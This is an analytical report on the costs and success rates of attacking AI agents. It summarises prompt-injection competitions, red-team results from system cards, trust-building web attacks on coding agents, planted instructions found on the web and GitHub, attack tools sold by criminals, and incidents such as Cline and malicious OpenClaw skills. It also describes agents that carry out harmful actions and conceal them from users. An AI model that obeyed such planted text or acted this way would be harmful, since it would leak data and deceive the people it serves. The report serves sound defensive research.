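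EchoLeak would have exposed a company's mail and documents. Criminals were already stealing this kind of material on a large scale without exploiting AI agents. In Verizon's data, thieves took internal data in 67% of breaches, and Verizon says "internal" mostly means emails, plans and reports.

### Old flaws and slow repairs

Attackers can use a software flaw until the system's owner fixes it. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and Verizon used scans of more than 13,000 organisations to measure how quickly they fixed these vulnerabilities. In 2025, organisations completely fixed 26% of the catalogued vulnerabilities found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

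Verizon attributes the decline mainly to volume. The median organisation had 16 such vulnerabilities to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. A separate set of more than a billion scan records suggests there is also a limit on how fast organisations can fix them. In each year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% of cases were still open a week after detection, and that share barely changed despite more tools and more pressure from regulators.

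Attackers can exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders typically repair them. In a summary of its 2026 report, Microsoft says the time from disclosure of a vulnerability to exploitation is under ten days. Once someone discovers a vulnerability in the wild, the median time to a working attack is less than 24 hours. A patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what was repaired. If the repair takes the median 43 days, an attacker who needs ten days to start still has about a month to exploit the flaw.

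Many attackers don't need a new vulnerability. Verizon found that, of 991 catalogued vulnerabilities with some exploitation over 12 months, nearly half were attacked almost every day. Four-fifths of that group dated from before 2024. Brokers were also selling access gained through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two sets of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, two to three years after their disclosure. This fits the model of the work-averse attacker, who keeps using an old exploit while it still earns money. However, Verizon's data include attempts as well as successes, and a script left running on a forgotten server can produce attempts every day without breaking in anywhere.

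That model and Microsoft's evidence of exploitation within days can both be true, because attackers work in different ways. Some groups specialise in speed. One ransomware group, which Microsoft calls Storm-1175, went from breaking into a web-facing system to deploying ransomware in as little as 24 hours. Other groups keep trying flaws from years ago because enough owners have never patched them.

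### Why a share of breaches is not a measure of value

It would be easy to read Verizon's percentages as a ranking of how good each method is. But a method's share depends on how often attackers try it as well as on how well it works:

share = (attempts × success rate) / all breaches

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts with one method, at $1 each, and succeed 0.5% of the time. They make 100 attempts with another, at $500 each, and succeed half the time. Both methods produce 50 breaches and so account for the same share of breaches, but each breach costs the criminals $200 with the first method and $1,000 with the second. The share also leaves out what the attacker gained, so a breach that yields a list of phone numbers counts the same as one that shuts down a retailer for weeks.

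If every software flaw disappeared tomorrow, breaches would fall by less than the 31% now attributed to them, because many of the attackers would buy a password or telephone the help desk instead. Some would give up, and others would move to easier victims. Marginal uplift depends on how many would do each of these things, which can't be worked out from a count of past breaches.

In early March 2026, an international operation disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents phishing tools to criminals. SC Media, citing Microsoft, reports that Tycoon2FA attacks fell by 15% that month, after rising by 44% in February. That left attacks about 22% above their January level. Tycoon2FA's operators moved to different hosting and new web addresses, and the service partly recovered. These figures cover only one service, so they don't show how many of its customers switched to a competitor. They do suggest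 that removing a popular tool can set criminals back much less than its market share would imply.

Breach statistics will be slow to show how much attacks on AI agents help attackers. Any new kind of attack starts with a share of breaches near zero, whether it is worthless or extremely valuable.

### AI is improving the older methods

Verizon worked with Anthropic to find out what criminals ask AI models to do. Anthropic supplied data on 793 malicious users it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. It classified their requests using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The median user asked for help with about 15 techniques, and a few asked for help with 40 or 50.

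In Anthropic's sample of people who misused its models, nearly all the attack techniques were familiar. The median technique appeared in 55 known pieces of malware or hacking tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning that at most one known tool used them. When users wanted help breaking in, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting software flaws. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, and Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risks. More skilled attackers may have avoided detection or used other models.

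Verizon observes that phishing's share of breaches has hardly changed in several years, and suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That inference is weak, because if AI had made phishing and software exploits more productive at the same rate, the number of breaches would have risen but phishing's share would have stayed the same.

Direct comparisons suggest the opposite, but they need careful reading. According to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), 54% of recipients click on phishing emails that AI has written and sent automatically, compared with 12% for standard ones. Even the 12% is more than eight times the median click rate in Verizon's simulations, so the two sets of figures must come from very different conditions. The ratio between the 54% and the 12% is probably more reliable than either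 figure. Mail filters were equally likely to stop both kinds of email, so a company with good filters still avoids most of the extra clicks.

AI may matter more for software flaws, but it does not explain most of the rise in Verizon's figures. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the growing backlog of patches more than AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. Their breach data end in October 2025, about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

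Microsoft's 2026 findings cover more recent attacks by AI systems. Between April and June 2026, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no human help, although the network had no defenders. The first documented case of an AI system automatically carrying out ransomware extortion followed in early July, and the security firm Sysdig named it JADEPUFFER. Microsoft has since seen other intrusions that resemble it. All of them exploited known vulnerabilities in internet-facing services, as other attackers already do.

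Microsoft says the volume of such attacks is still low, and that people still direct most complex intrusions in important ways. But it also says AI has cut the stage after the break-in to minutes (Coker, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine). A security team that relied on noticing an intruder within a day or two has lost much of its protection against the older methods.

An agent vulnerability gives attackers less of an added advantage when known software flaws become easier to exploit. This effect is largest at firms that patch slowly, because easier exploitation helps attackers most there. A firm that patches within days is less exposed to attacks on known flaws, but it remains exposed to undisclosed ones.

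The change is also spreading to attackers without access to the leading models. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks. By that estimate, criminals could have the abilities demonstrated from April to June 2026 on their own computers between November 2026 and January 2027.

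## What does it cost to attack an AI agent, and how often does it work?

A criminal choosing between hijacking AI agents and buying passwords would want to know how much each attempt costs and how often it makes money. Most published tests measure only how often a model follows a planted instruction. That is just one stage of an attack, so an attack can do well on these tests and still rarely succeed overall.

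### From a planted message to money

In an attack like EchoLeak, a criminal emails instructions to companies and hopes that an assistant reads them. The criminal has to find companies that use the assistant and get the email past their mail filters. Someone must then ask the assistant a question that makes it retrieve the email, and the model must follow the instructions. The assistant also needs access to something valuable and permission to act on it without asking the user first. The data must then leave the company without a security filter stopping it, and the criminal must turn it into money.

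Suppose half the emails sent to companies with the assistant get in front of the model, and the model follows the instructions 90% of the time. In 40% of those cases the assistant has the necessary access and permissions, and in 30% of what remains the data gets out. The chance that one email leads to a theft is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 5.4%

Even if the model followed every planted instruction, the chance would rise to only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%. Without that increase, if one theft in ten brings in a payment, about one email in 185 earns money.

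These numbers are invented, and each is the chance of passing a stage after passing all the earlier ones. Some of them, such as the share of companies whose agent can reach valuable data, are also factors in the target density. An estimate that uses both these numbers and the target density should count each shared factor only once.

### Hundreds of people attacking 13 models

The largest recent test of indirect prompt injection was a three-week public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The organisers prepared conversations in which an agent was partway through a task, such as sorting email or fixing code. Contestants wrote the text for one part of the conversation that an outsider might control, such as a marketing email or a comment in a file. They could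 try as often as they liked and adapt their attacks to how the agent responded.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then concealed it in its reply to the user. Contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requiring concealment roughly halved the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also concealed it in about 53% of those.

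At these rates, a contestant needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Opus 4.5. If each attempt took two minutes, a success would take less than half an hour against Gemini and almost seven hours against Opus. Successes accumulated fairly steadily throughout the competition, so contestants don't seem to have been running out of attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to make the agent take. A real attacker would have to find out or guess what the agent was doing and which tools it had.

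But the average rate could also understate the danger, because it includes every failed draft, whereas a criminal would test drafts in private and send only the version that worked. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models they had broken before, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Under identical conditions, a message that has worked once may therefore have a 50% chance of working again, even if 99.5% of all attempts against that model fail. It is unclear how much of that advantage would remain in a real company, where the conversation and tools are different.

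### Adapting and trying again

A government test suggests that attacks on an AI agent can work on tasks they weren't designed for. In January 2025, CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model using some of the office tasks, and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems, which they hadn't been designed for.

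CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks must have failed every time. Multiplying a single-try rate by a large number of tries therefore exaggerates how much repetition helps attackers.

Results like these go out of date quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition with almost 2,000 participants, 22 models and about 1.8 million attempts. When the researchers turned a set of the attacks into a benchmark, the success rate approached 100% within ten tries for most models. A year later, Anthropic stopped reporting results on that benchmark. It explained in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) that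 its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

### What the newer system cards report

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers several kinds of attack on the model. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, on 9 November, but the variation between tests of Fable 5.1 is still informative. Some tests used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, which learns from its successes and failures.

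| Test of Fable 5.1 | Tries allowed | Did the attacker adapt? | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,804 known attacks in 37 scenarios | 1 or 15 | No | 0.1% in one try; 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Trained on these scenarios against earlier models | 9.26% of tries; 31 scenarios | 2.05% of tries; 18 scenarios |
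| Coding, newer version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Trained longer, on more varied attacks | 56.87% of tries; 38 scenarios | 12.80% of tries; 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Optimised on these scenarios | 0.07% of tries; 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries; 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an earlier model | 2.64% of tries; 10 scenarios | 0% |

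The safeguards in the coding and computer tests are probes that check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. The browsing test adds a second system that blocks dangerous actions.

Each coding result gives the share of tries that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one try did. The first figure matters to a criminal who sends one message to each of many companies, while the second matters more to a spy who can keep trying against one company. With safeguards on, the newer Shade succeeded in only 13% of its tries, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

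Success rates depend heavily on the quality of the attacker. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no probes, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its tries and the newer version in 90.93%, with the same scenarios and number of tries. A low rate in a system card may therefore mean that the model is hard to attack or that the testers' attacks were weak.

Anthropic considers the newer Shade test useful but far more generous to attackers than real conditions. An attacker does not normally know the target's set-up in such detail, and hundreds of tries would increase the risk of detection. These are good reasons not to use the 57% figure in an estimate of real attacks. They apply less to attackers who can build a copy of the target's set-up and practise on it, because their failed attempts would not alert the victim.

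The practice runs need not cost much. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). At that price, a practice run with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 20 cents, and 200 such runs would cost $40. Learning how the target has configured its agent, and what other filters an attack must pass, costs more.

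### Differences between models and products

The same attack can work well against one agent and badly against another. Among the models not made by Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant to the set of known attacks, which succeeded against it within 15 tries 9.2% of the time. Against most of the others, they succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, but Gray Swan ran the tests. It tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general misuse filters on, and the other models as their makers offer them to the public.

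NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack in the 2026 competition. Attacks developed against resistant models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was rare. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, the 44 sampled attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker who develops an exploit against a resistant model can therefore reuse it widely, provided that the scenario is similar enough.

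An attack's chance of success also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 showed the opposite pattern and was much more vulnerable to Shade when coding than when using a computer. An attacker therefore cannot infer much about a product's vulnerability from which model it uses.

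These differences mean that bulk attacks on agents take more work. A phishing email for Microsoft passwords works in much the same way at every company that uses Microsoft accounts, but a malicious instruction may need rewriting for an agent with different tools or different instructions from its operator. Some attacks need little rewriting, however. In the competition, contestants used minor variations on a single template to succeed in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models.

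### Cheating a customer-service agent

A refund gives the attacker money directly, so attacks on customer-service agents avoid some of the difficulty of selling stolen data. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested such attacks with 100 scripts covering ten types of business. The attacker was the customer, who wrote directly to the agent and tried to get a concession that company policy did not allow. The attacker therefore did not need to hide an instruction in other material or wait for the agent to find it.

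Two language models scored each agent's first reply from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success. After adjustment for the type of business and the scoring model, the success rate ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. The rate varied more by type of business, from about 56% against airline support to 28% against a hotel front desk and a few percent against a second-hand marketplace.

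Zhang's experiment used only 100 scripts spread over ten businesses, so these rates are weak evidence about airlines in general. The scripts were fixed, so the attacker could not adapt or continue the conversation. The agents also had no tools, which means a successful attack produced only a promise of a refund. If a passenger asks for $300, the agent agrees 56% of the time, and the airline honours one such promise in five, an attempt is worth about $34. Whether the fraud is worthwhile depends on how often airlines honour these promises, which the experiment could not measure.

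Zhang also did not compare the agents with human staff, whom customers could already deceive or wear down. The agent's weakness helps a fraudster only to the extent that the agent gives away more than a person would or allows many more attempts. The customer usually has to give a name and a booking, which makes repeated fraud easier to trace.

### Earning a coding agent's trust

*The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied a slower kind of fraud against coding agents that search the web while doing office work. The attacker builds a website that gives correct, useful advice on a task. After several pieces of advice that the agent can check, the site presents a harmful action as another required step.

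The researchers built 56 simulated business systems, combining eight kinds of work with seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data or deleting files. Each attack had up to two tries and counted as a success only if the server recorded the harmful change; a compliant reply was not enough. Attacks succeeded in 48 of the 56 systems against Codex with GPT-5.5, 38 against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 34 against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus, an average of 71.4%. Four established injection methods averaged between 20% and 32% in the same systems.

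Against Codex, the attack succeeded in 25% of the systems without the preliminary help and in 85.7% after five useful steps. Removing any one of five persuasive elements, such as the claimed deadline, also cut its success to 29% or less.

Xu and colleagues tested separately whether an agent would find such a site on the public web. For safety, they published only the genuine advice. ZCode found the right site in 46 of 56 tasks and followed its advice in 43, or 76.8%. In the ten tasks where it didn't find the site, other pages with similar titles ranked higher in the search results. Multiplying 76.8% by ZCode's 67.9% rate in the attack test gives a rough estimate of 52% for both stages. The estimate is rough because it combines two experiments and because the researchers wrote the sites to match tasks they had chosen themselves.

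A real attacker would have to know which task the company gives its agent, what the agent will search for, and enough about the company's systems to name a real feature and make the harmful step plausible. Xu and colleagues list five such pieces of knowledge but do not estimate how many hours it takes to gather them or build a convincing site, and they did not measure earnings. Getting the agent to send a signed document to an outside party was the most consistently successful harm, working in all 24 tests. To profit from it, the attacker would still need the recipient to pay or ship something because of the document.

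A criminal who attacks in bulk prepares once for all targets, which makes sense only if many companies do the task in the same way, for example because they use the same popular software. A spy interested in one company may be able to justify the preparation for that target alone, but must then wait for the company's agent to run the right search.

The study also tested a defence that made the agent check, before any sensitive action, that the user or the company's rules had called for it, that no safer route existed and that the permissions allowed it. The two agents that used this defence resisted every attack and completed all their tasks. But the researchers tried it only against the original attack. Given CAISI's jump from 11% to 81%, this result is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who adapts.

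### How long an exploit lasts

Attackers recover the cost of developing an exploit only while it works, and the vendor of a hosted agent can block it for every customer overnight.

Suppose an exploit costs $10,000 to develop, a criminal sends it to 100 companies a day, and 6% of attempts end in a theft. If the vendor stops the attack after two days, the criminal gets 12 thefts at a development cost of about $830 each, more than the $700 brokers charge for an ordinary company account. If the attack lasts 60 days, the cost falls to about $28 per theft, and hijacking agents looks much cheaper than buying access.

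No good data exist on how long real exploits against agents keep working, but vendors' tests offer some clues. New safeguards can weaken many attacks at once, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an attacker that had 100 tries in each simulated setting. Improved safeguards cut the attacker's success rate from 7.6% to 1.4% against Opus 4.5, and from 10.7% to 2.0% against the older Sonnet 4.

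A new model can have a similar effect. In browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of tries against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5, both with extended reasoning. Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 system card on 28 May 2026, according to VentureBeat, and Opus 5 followed in July. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their sample of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker with a collection of exploits for the older Gemini would have lost many of them in the upgrade, though far from all.

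Upgrading an agent's model can make the agent easier to attack. Xu and colleagues found that their attack succeeded in 25% of the systems when ZCode used GLM-5.1 and in 67.9% when it used the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. They suggest that the newer model completes tasks more readily and checks less.

An exploit for an older model can also keep working after an upgrade if the new product still sends some requests to that model. When a filter judges that a request to Fable 5.1 may involve hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so an exploit for Opus 4.8 could still work if the malicious text or the task triggered the filter. In the test with the newer version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. Every successful attack went through it, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

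Central control also doesn't guarantee a quick repair, since Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak. The short lifetimes in the example apply mainly when the vendor notices an attack in progress and can block it with a simple change. An attacker is therefore safer quietly targeting a few victims than sending thousands of emails, but must then recover the development cost from fewer thefts.

Unpredictable models make an attacker's work harder even before anyone fixes the vulnerability. A message that worked in testing may fail on the next run, and the attacker may not know whether the cause was bad luck, a different configuration or a new safeguard. A stolen password gives much clearer feedback, because the attacker can see whether it opens the account.

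### What bounties and prizes say about price

Many companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. If researchers regularly earn a $5,000 bounty for a certain kind of flaw, they presumably expect finding one to cost them less than $5,000 in time and expenses. A bounty can therefore give a rough upper limit on what it costs the most efficient researchers to find a flaw. If nobody claims the bounty, the flaw may be hard to find, or the bounty may be too low to attract skilled researchers.

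Competition prizes are weaker evidence of the same kind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences. Contestants had to make the agent complete both the attacker's task and the user's. The organisers paid $8,000 to the overall winner and $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, although a criminal has no reason to care how short a prompt is.

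Dziemian and colleagues' competition had a prize pool of $40,000, or $4.63 for each of its 8,648 successful attacks. That average is not a market price for an exploit, because many of the attacks were variations on one another, most contestants could not count on winning anything, and some probably took part for practice or reputation. Contestants also attacked prepared scenarios, so they did not have to find the target or its exact weak point themselves.

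Even a payment for a flaw in a real product would be an imperfect guide to what criminals would pay. A vendor normally pays for a demonstration and then repairs the flaw. A criminal pays for expected profit and may get nothing if the vendor repairs the flaw first. But a criminal developer can sell the same exploit to many buyers. Some researchers will accept less from a vendor than they would demand from a gang, because bounties offer legal income and public credit. The size of a bounty also depends on the vendor's budget and how much it wants reports about that product.

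Prices in criminal markets would be better evidence of demand, especially if buyers who had used one exploit came back for another. Allodi found stand-alone exploits for ordinary software selling for nearly $3,000 in a Russian market. If an exploit for a widely used agent sold for a similar price, that would indicate that the buyer expected to earn more than that from it before the vendor fixed the vulnerability.

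## Are attackers exploiting AI agents in practice?

Attackers are planting instructions for AI agents on web pages, in software projects and in add-ons that agents install. Most of the planted text researchers have found is harmless or crude. A few attacks have succeeded, mainly against programmers, but the largest documented losses involving AI products came from stolen tokens and ordinary malicious software.

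### Planted text on the web

The public web is the easiest place to look for indirect prompt injection. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched for such attacks in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. The researchers first searched for typical phrases, such as demands that an AI ignore its instructions. Most of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection. To filter these out, the researchers had Google's language model, Gemini, judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, then checked the remaining cases by hand.

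Most of the genuine cases were pranks, search manipulation or attempts to control how AI systems used a site. One page told assistants to change their tone, and some businesses wanted assistants to promote them over competitors. Another site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The researchers found only a few instructions to steal data, and the example they published was a site owner's experiment. Other pages told agents to delete all files on the user's computer, an attack that Google considered unlikely to work. Attackers had made little use of the advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

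Google also found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in the one from November 2025. It published no counts, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of the same archive, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases. It confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, because one site can repeat the same sentence on thousands of pages. The number of pages is therefore a poor measure of how many people are trying to manipulate AI systems.

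The sites' own operators had planted 81% of the instructions, while 1.8% came from users' comments and posts. Many operators were defending themselves against AI systems that copy their pages. After adding cases from two other search services, Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,000 instructions meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 meant to expose AI visitors, and 1,500 meant to improve someone's reputation. The most common template was an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

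The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing such instructions, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received a page as plain text obeyed up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its original structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are far below those of the strongest laboratory attacks, probably because few of the people who planted the instructions had tested them against a particular agent. Even when a model obeyed, the result would often have been only nonsense.

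Some web pages are written to make AI agents spend money. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes pages with instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. In July, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. A thief paid in cryptocurrency would not need a money mule to move the funds, because no bank can reverse the payment. But the agent must have access to the victim's wallet and permission to pay without asking for approval.

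Unit 42 rated each case by what its author apparently wanted, because defenders can rarely see which attempts succeed. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as "critical" even if no agent with access to a database ever reads it. In 14.2% of cases, the author apparently wanted to destroy data, which would make most criminals no money. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output.

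The most elaborate case was an advertisement for "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. A fraudster could plausibly make money this way, since the scam targets ordinary shoppers and requires no access to anyone's files. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in real use. Fraudsters can also get past reviewers by showing them a harmless version of the page, so the attack would help them only by getting additional advertisements through.

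### Attacks on coding agents

GitHub, where programmers store and discuss much of the world's software, is a better place to attack AI agents than the open web. Many projects use agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes. Anyone with an account can write text that these agents will read, and the agents often hold credentials that let them change the project's code.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents. The search covered about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. In an earlier trial using keyword searches, 116 of 123 candidates were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection.

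They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI. About two thirds were notes for a project's own agents, such as a record of which agent was working on which task. Another 374 were instructions to a team's AI reviewer about language, tone or format, and 345 were defensive, such as instructions for agents to leave certain parts to humans. Only 43, or one in every 3.3 million items, were attacks on someone else's agent.

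These attackers chose their targets deliberately. If they had chosen at random, a project receiving 10,000 items a year would see one such attack every 330 years. More than half of the attacks were aimed at a project's own agents for sorting reports, reviewing code or running automatic checks. One in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had read the project's configuration first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with the project behind Google's Gemini command-line tool. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

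Reading a public configuration and writing a paragraph takes very little work compared with the three months Aim spent on EchoLeak. The possible gain is also large because an attacker who can change a popular project's code can reach everyone who installs it. A small number of attempts could therefore cause a lot of harm.

To see whether the 43 attacks could have worked, Nakibly and Babo replayed them against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. None succeeded once the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the text. Projects can add this defence with little effort, but it doesn't stop instructions written in plain view. On the web, 37.8% of the planted text in Unit 42's data was visible. Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text, so their count leaves out visible attacks.

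Between June and September 2026, the rate of hidden text addressed to AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new reports and proposed changes. Projects wrote much of this text to coordinate their own agents, a use that grew fivefold in those four months. These notes create a new opportunity for attackers, because anyone who can comment can imitate them. In ten projects, 47 notes recorded an approval or a skipped check. If an agent trusts such notes, an attacker could mislead it with a forged one that doesn't look like an attack.

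### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to advertise tools for attacking agents. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint, describes products that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. At that price, a buyer who gained access to one ordinary company account every four months would pay about $600 per account, before counting labour, compared with the $700 that brokers charge.

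The calendar tool has a clear advantage over phishing because the user doesn't have to click on anything. Some calendars add invitations automatically, and an agent that summarises the user's day then reads them. In Proofpoint's published example, the invitation contains instructions for the agent to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. Other products look less useful to attackers. One PDF generator, for example, hides its text in a part of the file that an agent may never process.

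The advertisements are evidence that someone thinks these tools will sell. They do not show how many criminals have bought one or whether any buyer has made money. Evidence that customers renewed their subscriptions for several months would be much stronger.

Proofpoint had seen little use of these techniques in real attacks. It speculates that criminals have too little incentive to change their methods while attacks on people still work so well. The model of the work-averse attacker predicts the same. But criminals may also have tried to hijack agents and found that it seldom worked. If Proofpoint is right, better defences against phishing could push criminals towards agents fairly quickly. If failed attempts are the reason, criminals would turn to agents only when the attacks became more reliable or the agents gained more access.

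### Companies that plant instructions

Some legitimate businesses manipulate AI agents. *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (Search Engine Roundtable, February 2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button gave the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A company that succeeds may win customers without having to sell stolen data or launder money. The alternatives, advertising and conventional search manipulation, can be expensive.

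In December, a developer found that the official command-line tool of the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud was returning error messages containing requests for AI agents to send the computer's login name, its internet address and the instructions they were working under, among other details. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company said this was meant to prevent automated abuse and that it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data. The case shows how an instruction can reach an agent through a supplier that its user has good reason to trust.

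Attacks on AI systems look more common in Microsoft's data on AI applications running on its Azure cloud. Microsoft attributes about 90% of the attack activity to four techniques: malicious link injection (52%), jailbreaks (16%), abuse of tools and agents (12%), and abuse of identities and credentials (10%). Only some of this activity involves agent vulnerabilities. In a jailbreak, for instance, users usually try to get a model to break its rules, without hijacking anyone else's agent. The percentages also describe activity rather than successful attacks, so they don't measure losses.

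### What happened in the known incidents

To estimate uplift, we need to know what the AI contributed to each breach. The attacker may have got in by fooling an agent, broken in by other means and then used the victim's AI as a tool, or exploited an ordinary weakness in a product that happened to contain AI. News reports often describe all three as attacks on AI.

The attack on Cline, a popular AI coding tool, is the clearest case of an attacker getting in through an AI agent. Cline's developers used an agent to sort bug reports. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a demonstration that text in a report's title could start a chain of steps that would let an attacker steal the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline. About a week later, somebody used a stolen credential to release a tampered version, which users downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours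 before it was removed. According to Khan, another person had found the method and used it against the project. The tampered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without asking the user, but the attacker could have installed something much more harmful.

Six months earlier, attackers had stolen the same kind of credential from Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software, without fooling an AI. They exploited an ordinary flaw in how the project's automatic checks handled the titles of proposed changes. An existing method therefore worked against a similar project, although nobody knows whether one would have worked against Cline.

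AI did play a part later in the Nx attack. The attackers released tampered versions of Nx that collected passwords and keys from each computer and instructed any AI command-line tools installed there to search for more. Microsoft reports that the attack leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. The malware was already running on the victims' computers, so an ordinary script could have searched the same disks. The AI tools may have found more than a script would have, as a language model did in Carlini and colleagues' search of Enron's emails.

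In July 2025, an outsider added an instruction to the official extension for Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had been installed nearly a million times. Amazon said that a syntax error prevented the code from running and that no customers were harmed. The outsider got in through an access token with excessive permissions in the project's publishing system. Someone who can alter an official extension can also add ordinary destructive code, so the AI gave the attacker no new ability.

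### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an AI agent, became very popular in early 2026. Users extend it with "skills", files that tell the agent how to perform a task, and most get them from a public registry called ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from a single account. Some had names similar to those of popular skills. Once installed, the malicious skills led to infostealers (malware that steals data) or directed the agent to find and send credentials. The attackers wanted browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for AI services.

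Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old, so each attempt took almost no money or effort. The attackers could fail repeatedly and still make money from a few victims. The attack was scalable and didn't require finding a new flaw.

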